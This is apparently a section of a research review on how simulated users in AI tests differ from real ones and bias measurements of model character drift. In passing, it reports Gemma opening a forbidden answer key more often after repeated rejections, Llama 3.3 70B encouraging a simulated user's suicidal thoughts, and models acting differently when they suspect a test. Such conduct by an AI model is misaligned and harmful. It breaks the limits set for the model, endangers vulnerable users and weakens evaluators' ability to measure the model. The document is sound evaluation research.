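| What the user does | Rejections | Difficult user | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects answers to ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | 4.25 |
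| Rejects answers to impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Dismisses the model and keeps changing the demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| Is in crisis, but rejects nothing | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Repeated rejection affected Gemma's actions as well as its tone. In 72 further scenarios, Gemma had a chance to misbehave after either seven rejections or seven neutral replies. It misbehaved 65% of the time after rejections and 49% of the time after neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from Gemma opening a forbidden answer key.

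These results apply mainly to one model. In the eight-turn test by Soligo and colleagues, over 70% of Gemma 27B's conversations reached a frustration score of 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Frustration is also only one kind of drift, and a model can start acting like a devoted companion without sounding frustrated. A user in crisis barely raised frustration scores, although Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures moved models away from their default character.

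Several experiments vary the user's courtesy, but they measure answer quality. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) asked three models exam questions in tones from very polite to very rude, and found small effects on accuracy that were mostly not statistically significant. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), rude prompts sometimes did better than polite ones. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that polite prompts raised average response quality by up to 11%, but not consistently across models and languages. These results are weak evidence that courtesy has little effect on drift, since a model could answer a law question equally well in either tone and still be much warmer in one.

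We know of no experiment that varies typos, message length or changes of subject and measures the tested model's character, so we rely on reasoning about how these habits might affect it. They could plausibly do so in four ways: through the content of the latest message, how long the conversation lasts and who stays in it, imitation between the two models, and the tested model's suspicion that it is in a test.

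### The latest message

A simulated user with a complete practical goal sends mostly practical requests, which tend to keep a model in its default character. A real user who asks for help with a household budget might mention in the sixth message that they are about to leave their husband. A simulator whose goal is "make a household budget" will probably just finish the budget, so the tested model will never receive the message that might have caused drift. A test on practical subjects would then underestimate drift.

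A simulator that never changes the subject could hide drift in conversations that start with a practical task, but it could exaggerate drift in those that start with an emotional topic. When playing a grieving user, it may write about grief in every message, whereas a real person might break off to ask for a recipe. Such requests can bring a model back towards its usual character, as an exchange about converting units did in the study by Ding and colleagues.

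Missing challenges have a more predictable effect, at least on models like Gemma. Simulated users will provoke too little frustration and rule-breaking if they seldom reject answers, and too much if they argue more than real users do. Timing also matters, because a simulated user that disputes its own character's false beliefs, as GPT-6 Luna did, could prevent the drift that the tester wants to observe.

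### Who is still there at turn 15

Many simulated users stay in a conversation too long. On τ-bench, as Chen points out, the simulated customer stops only when it has satisfied its goal, so it can't leave because it has lost interest. Staying longer gives the tested model more turns to drift, but it also changes which conversations are left to measure.

Suppose 15% of people leave after each turn. To reach turn 15, a person has to stay 14 times, so about 10% (0.85¹⁴) get there. If only 2% of simulated users leave after each turn, about 75% (0.98¹⁴) reach turn 15.

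Now suppose that a tenth of real conversations are absorbing, such as long exchanges about a delusion, and lose only 5% of users per turn. About 49% of these reach turn 15, compared with 10% of the others. They therefore make up

(0.1 × 0.49) / (0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.10) ≈ 35%

of the conversations left at that point. If simulated users leave every kind of conversation at the same 2% rate, the absorbing share stays at 10%.

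Suppose also that by turn 15 the model has drifted in 50% of the absorbing conversations and in 5% of the others.

| At turn 15, in the invented example | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations still going | 14% | 75% |
| Absorbing conversations, as a share of those | 35% | 10% |
| Drifted, as a share of conversations still going | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| Drifted, as a share of all conversations started | 2.9% | 7.2% |

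The same simulator understates drift in long conversations by half and overstates the number of people who would see it by more than a factor of two. Ending conversations at the wrong point can therefore make a model look too stable or too unstable, depending on the denominator the tester uses.

Leaving rates seem to vary in real logs. If every WildChat user had a 40% chance of leaving after each exchange, the average conversation length would match the logs, but only 0.6% of conversations would go beyond ten exchanges, compared with the actual 3.7%. Either people are much less likely to leave some conversations than others, or they become less likely to leave the longer they stay, though automated use may explain part of the difference.

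People also choose which model to talk to. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied 777,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A moderation tool flagged 0.20% to 7.03% of users' first messages as harassment, depending on which of 24 models they were talking to. For messages that followed a reply from the model, the range was only 0.34% to 2.26%. Most of the difference in hostility therefore came from the people each model attracted. Giving every model the same simulated users makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't predict how real users will treat each model.

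Zeng and colleagues also found that insults and threats accumulate during a session, and that users were more likely to turn hostile after the assistant had apologised. Gemma apologised profusely when users rejected its answers. Rejections may therefore lead to apologies that provoke harsher rejections, a loop that a patient simulator never starts. But a bad answer could also cause both the apology and the hostility.

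### Imitation

Chatbots adopt their users' language more than users adopt theirs. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat. For a speaker B replying to a speaker A, the convergence on a feature is

P(B uses it, given that A just has) − P(B uses it).

The value averaged 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for its users across types of function word, such as articles and negations. For common nouns, it was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users, though a reply to someone asking about a film almost has to use the word "film". Similarly, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that when models wrote replies for existing human conversations, they often matched the surrounding style more closely than people did.

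When a model also plays the user, both sides may imitate at the higher rate. In the debates run by Ko and Geiping, two different models ended up on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself, with a range of −1.3% to 68.0% across pairs. A flattering simulator might make the tested model more effusive, while one that sounds like an assistant might help keep it in character. A test with only one simulator can't show which of these effects is happening.

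Blevins found no consistent increase in imitation as conversations went on. This is some evidence against a runaway loop between a chatbot and a person, but it doesn't show what two models would do.

### Suspicion of a test

A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully, which would hide drift. It might also treat the conversation as fiction and play along, which would exaggerate drift. Some suspicion is common in simulated settings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. There is much less evidence about whether models suspect the user.

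Politeness alone should be weak evidence that a user is simulated. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone as polite in 5.6% of 250,000 conversations and as blunt in 81.5%. If one conversation in a thousand were a test and every simulated user were polite, a polite conversation would have about a 1.8% chance of being a test. However, a model may start from a much higher estimate of how common tests are, and several tells together would be stronger evidence than one. Correcting a single tell may also achieve little, since more realistic opening messages did not make whole Petri audits look more realistic.

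### The best case for spelling and courtesy

Style is present in every message, while challenges and changes of subject are occasional. Small effects of style could therefore add up, especially if the tested model copies the user's manner. Lu and colleagues found that the traits least similar to Llama 3.3 70B's default character included "flippant", "irreverent" and "sarcastic", while the most similar included "patient" and "diplomatic". A model that copies a careless, joking user's tone might move away from its default, whereas a courteous simulator would keep it there.

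Style could also distort the measurement itself. Besides using a judge model, Ding and colleagues describe each answer by six simple features, including its length and how many long dashes and line breaks it contains. If a model copied a user's formatting, these features would change even if the model's character stayed the same.

Typos raise a similar worry for measurements based on activations. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can break probes, here classifiers that detect malicious requests from a model's activations. A position on the Assistant Axis comes from the activations for the model's reply, not the user's message, so typos may disturb it less, but nobody seems to have checked this.

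The strongest opposing evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations. Their simulators presumably kept most of their habits of style in all four subjects, yet the tested models drifted only in the emotional and philosophical ones. Style may still matter within a subject, but it probably matters less than the subject itself.

In the table below, "too little" means that a test with simulated users would probably find less drift than real users would produce.

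| Tell | Likely direction of error | Route | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, bounded goals | Too little on practical subjects | Latest message | Moderate: such requests go with the default character, but nobody has varied the goal alone |
| Too few challenges | Too little frustration and rule-breaking | Latest message | Strongest: two controlled studies, but mostly of one model |
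| Challenges at the wrong moment | Too little when the user should hold a false belief | Latest message | Weak: the timing error has evidence, its effect on drift does not |
| Staying too long in every conversation | Too much per conversation started, too little among long ones | Who stays | Moderate: follows from arithmetic if leaving rates vary, but their link to drift is unmeasured |
| Never changing the subject | Too little on practical subjects, too much on emotional ones | Latest message | Weak |
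| Invented personal details | Too much if the details are emotional | Latest message | Weak |
| Praise and easy agreement | Probably too much | Imitation | Weak: models pass on flattery in debates |
| Courtesy | Unknown, probably small | Imitation, suspicion | Weak: small effects on accuracy, none measured on character |
| Wordiness | Unknown | Imitation, suspicion | Very weak |
| Clean spelling | Unknown, probably small | Suspicion | Very weak |

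### Why the effect on task success doesn't carry over

Replacing real users with simulated ones changes an agent's task success rate. The τ-bench agent tested by Zhou and colleagues had a success rate of 63.6% with people. The rate was higher with most general models playing the user, reaching as much as 77.8%, and lower with the four simulators trained to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

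The error isn't always large. The researchers also grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rate with each simulator and its success rate with people. The gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22.0 for HumanLike-7B, a model trained to write like a human. Between batches of people, the gap was 8.1 points, so GPT-4o predicted the agent's success with people nearly as well as another batch of people did.

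A tester can't use these figures to correct a drift measurement. Patience, full information and cooperation all make a task easier, so they raise the success rate. But a simulated user's habits can have opposing effects on drift, because patience gives the tested model more time to drift while bounded requests keep it from drifting. Drift also has no single definition, whereas task success can be defined as a correct final database. The same habit could reduce one kind of drift, such as frustration, and increase another, such as flattery.

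The biggest obstacle is that we have no baseline for how much models drift with human users, so we don't know whether simulated users make models look too stable or too unstable overall.

### Finding drift and estimating how often it happens

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the purpose of the test. One plausible conversation is enough to show that a model can drift. Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, which shows that it can produce such replies, even if few people would write exactly those messages. The main remaining doubt is whether the model treated the conversation as fiction.

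Estimating how often drift happens also requires the right mix of conversations. If π(*k*) is the share of real conversations that are of type *k*, and *d*(*k*) is the rate of drift in that type, then

overall rate of drift = Σ π(*k*) × *d*(*k*).

A simulator might give a usable estimate of *d*(*k*) for grieving users, but the tester decides how many grieving users to simulate. Lu and colleagues ran equal numbers of conversations on each of their four subjects. Equal numbers suit a comparison between subjects, but an average across them would be a poor guide to drift in ordinary use.

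It can be sensible to simulate an unrealistic mix of users. Only 0.9% of the conversations in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* had a rude user, so a realistic sample of 100 would contain about one. A tester who wants to know whether rudeness causes drift should simulate far more rude users than that, then weight the results by how common rude users really are when estimating the overall rate of drift.

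Automated auditors such as Petri search for conversations in which the model misbehaves. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what they find can depend on the context the auditor receives. Their success rate therefore depends on both the auditor and the model, and does not measure how often users would encounter the behaviour.

Realism becomes important again when a search for drift finds none. If a simulator never rejects an answer, the test can't show that the model would stay calm when a real person rejects one.

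### An experiment that could test the ranking

Researchers could test most of this ranking by rewriting real users' messages to change one tell at a time, then measuring drift the same way for each version. Prompting a simulator to be ruder or terser would be easier, but it could change more than the user's manner. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found that simulated users' unstated traits shift with the experimental condition. In their illustration, two simulated users both start as a 30-year-old man. The one whose health coach talks in technical terms becomes a serious athlete, while the one whose coach talks more generally becomes someone less active. Telling a simulator to be rude might likewise change the user's problem or past. Rewriting a real conversation avoids this because the person and the problem stay the same.

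The experiment would have five steps:

1. Choose long real conversations on both practical and emotional subjects, from people who have agreed to this use.
2. Prepare several versions of the user's messages. One is a plain paraphrase, and each of the others changes one tell, for example by adding thanks, correcting typos or replacing challenges with neutral replies.
3. Have people check that nothing else has changed.
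4. Give each version to the tested model. At fixed points, copy the conversation and put the same unrelated questions to the copy, as Ding and colleagues did.
5. Have a judge score the answers without seeing the conversation, so that the user's style can't influence the score.

The effect of a tell is then

average drift with the tell changed − average drift with the plain paraphrase.

*PersonaFactory* (2026), a method for rewriting users' messages in other styles, shows why the comparison needs a paraphrase. A classifier distinguished real WildChat messages from the rewrites with 84.6% accuracy and from plain paraphrases with 75.9% accuracy, so rewriting by a model evidently leaves traces of its own. It can also add content. Annotators checked 25 messages that a judge model had flagged for additions and confirmed most of the additions, including requirements that the original had left unstated.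 So a rewrite meant to change only courtesy could also introduce front-loading.

Some of the tools already exist. *perturber* (2026) offers separate rewrites that add typos, make a message wordier or change its voice. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) compares four versions of each prompt: clean, with features of second-language English, with typos, and with both. This tests whether the two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The same design could test whether courtesy and neat spelling make a model suspicious together when neither does alone.

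The researchers would also have to decide whether to keep the assistant's original replies or have the tested model write new ones. Keeping the originals makes the versions identical apart from the user's messages, but it stops small effects from building up through the model's own replies. If the model writes new replies, the person's next message may no longer fit. A compromise is to keep a real opening and let a simulator continue it for a few turns. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes this approach with real agent sessions and checks whether the continuation looks less realistic than the session it came from.

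Rewriting can't test the effect of leaving, because it doesn't change when the person left. To test that, researchers would need to estimate from logs how likely people are to leave each kind of conversation at each turn, and weight the drift results accordingly. Rewriting can test the other tells directly. The ranking would hold up if removing challenges or adding a change of subject altered drift much more than adding thanks or correcting typos.

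## Can the tells be removed, and does removing them improve the test?

Developers can reduce many of the tells, but this doesn't always make a test more accurate. Prompts that describe the tells have corrected some and made others worse. Training models on real users' messages makes their writing much more human, but these models are often poor at following a detailed scenario, which a drift test usually requires.

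### Telling the simulator about its habits

The easiest way to remove the tells is to describe them in the simulator's prompt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks from τ-bench. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and formality, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

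| Behaviour | People | Standard prompt | Prompt describing the tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The prompt roughly halved the gaps in politeness and front-loading. But the simulated customers now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, used even more long dashes, and became less likely to change strategy or use emotional words. On the User-Sim Index, their overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

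The agent's success rate with the simulated customers also became a worse predictor of its success rate with people. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the two rates across groups of similarly difficult tasks, rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

Nearly all of the fall in the index came from this error and from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. The prompt therefore improved politeness, which probably has little effect on drift, but worsened the imitation of how people react to errors, which probably has more.

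The experiment tested one prompt on one model, and it changed many instructions at once, so we can't tell which of them made the results worse. With only 50 tasks in five groups, the calibration error is also noisy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude only that correcting some behaviours can make others less like people's, not that prompting can't work.

Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a single instruction, which told GPT-4o to use polite expressions at most once or twice in a conversation. When they repeated their 18 retail tasks with it, the calibration error fell from 20.3 to 15.4 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, from 18.9 to 12.7 for Indian participants and from 15.6 to 11.4 for Kenyan participants. It rose from 11.7 to 14.1 for White Americans and from 17.6 to 18.6 for Nigerians.

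Chance may explain some of these changes. The agent's success rate with simulated users fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, which is three fewer successes in 90 conversations if each task ran five times, as in the original test. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty group. The researchers take this as a sign that difficulty estimates depend on the prompt, but a task that the agent solves half the time would change group in about 75% of repeats (1 − 252/1024) even with the same prompt. Repeating the test with the original prompt would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

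Giving the simulator a local name and city had equally uneven effects. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya.

An instruction about one behaviour is at least easier to check than a list. For example, Huang's instruction to react to whether the assistant agreed brought one simulator's sensitivity close to people's. Steering a model's activations instead of prompting it can also overshoot, as it did with expressions of doubt in the tutoring test.

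### Training on real users' messages

Training can teach habits that are hard to describe in a prompt. Naous and colleagues built UserLM-8b in four steps:

1. They removed near-duplicates from WildChat's English conversations, which left about 384,000. A single prompt template had appeared in as many as 81,000 conversations.
2. GPT-4o summarised each user's general aim.
3. They turned each conversation with *K* user messages into *K* + 1 examples. In each of the first *K*, the model sees the aim and the conversation so far and has to produce the user's next message. In the last, it has to produce a marker that ends the conversation.
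4. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on about a million of these examples, keeping some users' conversations aside for testing.

The training made the writing much more humanlike. Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, rated real users' opening messages 90% likely to be human on average, and UserLM-8b's 80%. The prompted assistants' messages averaged about 3% or less, even though their prompts asked for occasional typos and short messages.

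Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o. GPT-4o averaged 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that realistic users are harder to help and that prompted simulators make assistants look too good.

Errors by the simulator could explain part of the fall. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in a task, compared with about 85% to 87% for the two GPT simulators, and an assistant can't meet a requirement it never receives. UserLM-8b also tends to add requirements, which would make the tasks harder. Real people leave things out and add requirements too, but nobody measured how often they would on these tasks.

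The researchers' rules for UserLM-8b also made the tasks harder. They prevented the model from ending the conversation, and they discarded any message longer than 25 words because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem. They also banned certain opening words and exact repetitions because the unfiltered output wasn't good enough for the experiment. GPT-4o had no such limits when it played the user. Some of the gradual disclosure that made the test difficult therefore came from the rules rather than from what the model had learned about people.

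On τ-bench, which has a human baseline, UserLM-8b made the test harder than GPT-4o did, but less accurate. Its calibration error was 0.140, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4o, perhaps because trained simulators struggle with the benchmark's complicated instructions.

Results for another trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, varied with the task. On WildChat coding conversations, Mehri and colleagues found it about as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a divergence of 0.247. On τ-bench, it had the lowest User-Sim Index of the four trained simulators, at 46.9. The WildChat test gave simulators a brief general goal, while τ-bench gives them a detailed script.

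### Simulators as training partners

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so another way to judge a simulator is by whether people prefer the assistant it helped to train. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant against different simulators, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Two judge models scored each finished conversation, and reinforcement learning made replies that led to high scores more likely.

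They then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for a good answer.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Prompted to play a user | 53.6% |
| Prompted, but starting from a real first message | 56.6% |
| Prompted with varied personas | 57.7% |
| Trained on WildChat users' messages | 61.5% |

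WildBench comes from WildChat, so it may favour the WildChat simulator. But 283 people also compared some of the assistants side by side while working on writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original in 58.1% of choices, and to the one trained with the plain prompted simulator in 57.3%. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the original in only 50.6% of choices, which is not a detectable improvement.

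The most useful result for testers is that two trained assistants scored almost the same when the prompted simulator played the user (88.5 and 88.7 out of 100), but further apart when the WildChat simulator did (72.9 and 82.5). People also noticed a difference between the assistants, which a test using only the prompted simulator would have missed.

This is good evidence that training on real messages can make a simulator more useful, but only for measuring helpfulness in short conversations, here at most five exchanges. A simulator could also be useful for training an assistant because its behaviour is varied, even if much of it is unlike people's. Realism matters more in a drift test, where a strange message from the user could itself cause the drift.

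### Mixing simulators

Mixing assigns each conversation at random to one of several simulators. It works best when the simulators have different faults. For example, suppose half of real users are terse. If one simulator is terse in 90% of conversations and another in 10%, an equal mixture of the two is terse in half, which matches real users.

On coding, the best mixture Mehri and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed only a small part of the gap to real users. The largest improvement over the better model alone came from combining UserLM-8b with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. This reduced the divergence from 0.343 to 0.309, though UserLM-8b's training on WildChat may have helped. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Google's Gemma 4 31B, which behaves similarly, raised the divergence from 0.297 to 0.346.

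Mixing two simulators changes how common each kind of user is, but not how any one of them behaves. If neither simulator leaves after a bad answer, no conversation in the mixture will end that way. Mixing could therefore improve an estimate of how often drift occurs without making any conversation more realistic.

### Testing whether a remedy worked

A developer who changes a simulator needs a score that falls when the simulator gets worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested several scoring systems by deliberately making simulated users worse. They replayed real sessions with an ordinary simulated user and again with a faulty one, keeping the opening request and the agent the same. They planted ten faults, one at a time:

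- *Unfair judgments of agents:* the user favours a particular agent, or stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does.
- *Unrealistic patterns of behaviour:* the user approves broken work, stops too early, or front-loads.
- *Poor imitation of an individual:* the user pursues a different goal, forgets requirements, writes in another style, helps the agent debug, or switches language.

A scoring system caught a fault if at least one of its measures reliably scored the faulty conversations lower. Of three existing systems, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six faults, and VISTA caught five. None caught favouritism towards an agent.

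SimulatorArena's combined score ranked the user who approved broken work above the ordinary one in about 66% of pairs, and VISTA's did so in about 63%, counting ties as half. This may be because a user who approves everything has fewer chances to contradict their goal or profile. A developer who kept the highest-scoring simulator could end up with one that rarely objects.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own system detected all ten faults, some only narrowly, but they had designed it after finding these gaps. The measure that detected early stopping ranked the ordinary simulated user higher in only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for chance. Another of their measures, which compares the mix of message types with real users', rose by 18 points out of 100 when simulated users stopped early. The ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting their conversations short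 made the totals look more human. A remedy can therefore raise a realism score by adding a second error that hides the first.

Faults are harder to spot when only some simulated users have them. The same measure perfectly separated the faulty population from the ordinary one when every user in it approved broken work, but none of the system's population measures did better than chance when only half did.

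A simulator that scores higher on realism also isn't necessarily more useful for comparing agents. The researchers compared six simulators on how well they reproduced real users' ranking of nine agents. SimulatorArena's simulator did best, with a rank correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for a simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 that behaved more like real users overall. If there were no ties, the two simulators ordered 30 and 26 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, a difference of only four pairs.

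### Keeping to the scenario and behaving like a person

Drift tests have no ranking of this kind from real users to check against. A tester can still plant faults that matter for drift, such as making the simulated user welcome everything the model writes. One of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' ordinary simulated users came close to this. It asked for a video channel's logo and banner, and called the result "perfect" both when one agent supplied the images and when another supplied only instructions for generating them. If a simulated user responds as warmly to a delusional reply as to a sensible one, the test can't show how a person's objection would have affected the model.

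In a drift test, the simulated user also has to pursue a particular emotional or philosophical scenario, perhaps for 15 turns, while still behaving like a person. These demands can conflict, because a real person might change the subject or leave after three messages. Scoring the simulated user on keeping to the scenario would count both as failures, but a user who never did either would score lower on realism. The tester has to decide in advance which departures from the scenario to allow.

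UserLM-8b shows how hard it is to satisfy both demands. It learned when to end a conversation from users who mostly left early. If it left at the same rate as WildChat's users, a tester would need to start about 2,700 conversations to get 100 that went beyond ten exchanges. Preventing it from leaving would save money but remove one of its most human behaviors. Its training examples were also limited to 2,048 tokens, and 15 long chatbot replies can easily exceed that.

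One compromise might be to have a capable general model track the scenario and decide what the user reveals or objects to next, while a user language model writes the message. But the second model might drop an important detail or add another. TRACER's earlier version showed that a convincing style is not enough, so the tester would have to check the content of each message as well as its style.

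### Continuing from a real opening

Another option is to keep the opening of a real conversation and have a simulator continue as the user. The scenario, the first disclosures and the user's manner then come from a real person. For example, a tester could start just after someone has mentioned a bereavement, instead of having a simulator invent the earlier turns.

Suh and colleagues' results suggest that starting simulated conversations with a real user message helps, but less than using the WildChat simulator. On WildBench, the assistant trained with a real first message won 55% of comparisons with the one trained on fully simulated users. It lost 60% of comparisons with the one trained against the WildChat simulator.

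A simulator can also start making different choices from the real person soon after taking over. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' replays, a beginner asks for help with starting a video channel. The real person chose alternate history as the subject and named the channel Timeline Zero Stories. From the same opening, the simulated user chose internet mysteries and the name Ghosts in the Network. The researchers' judge labelled this a major change of goal, while VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks for keeping to the goal. It isn't clear which is right, because the agent's suggestions had also changed, and the real person might have chosen differently if given the new ones.

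Longer openings leave the simulator less to invent, but they contain replies from the original chatbot, which the tested model will treat as its own. If the original chatbot had already become unusually intimate, the tested model may continue in that style, and the test would then measure how well it recovers from another model's drift. Replacing those replies with the tested model's own would avoid this, but the person's next message might no longer make sense.

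Long openings also exclude people who left after two messages, so the results apply only to conversations that have already lasted as long as the opening. Suitable openings may be scarce too, since few WildChat conversations are long and people in distress may not want researchers to reuse what they wrote.

This method is safest with short continuations. For training assistants, Suh and colleagues suggest limiting the number of simulated turns after a real opening, and the same limit would suit drift tests. A tester could take one real conversation, start separate continuations after its second, sixth and tenth messages, and run each for three turns. This would show how the model behaves at different stages while keeping the simulator's influence small. It would miss drift that builds up from the tested model's own replies over more than three turns, so the tester would still need some longer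 simulations.
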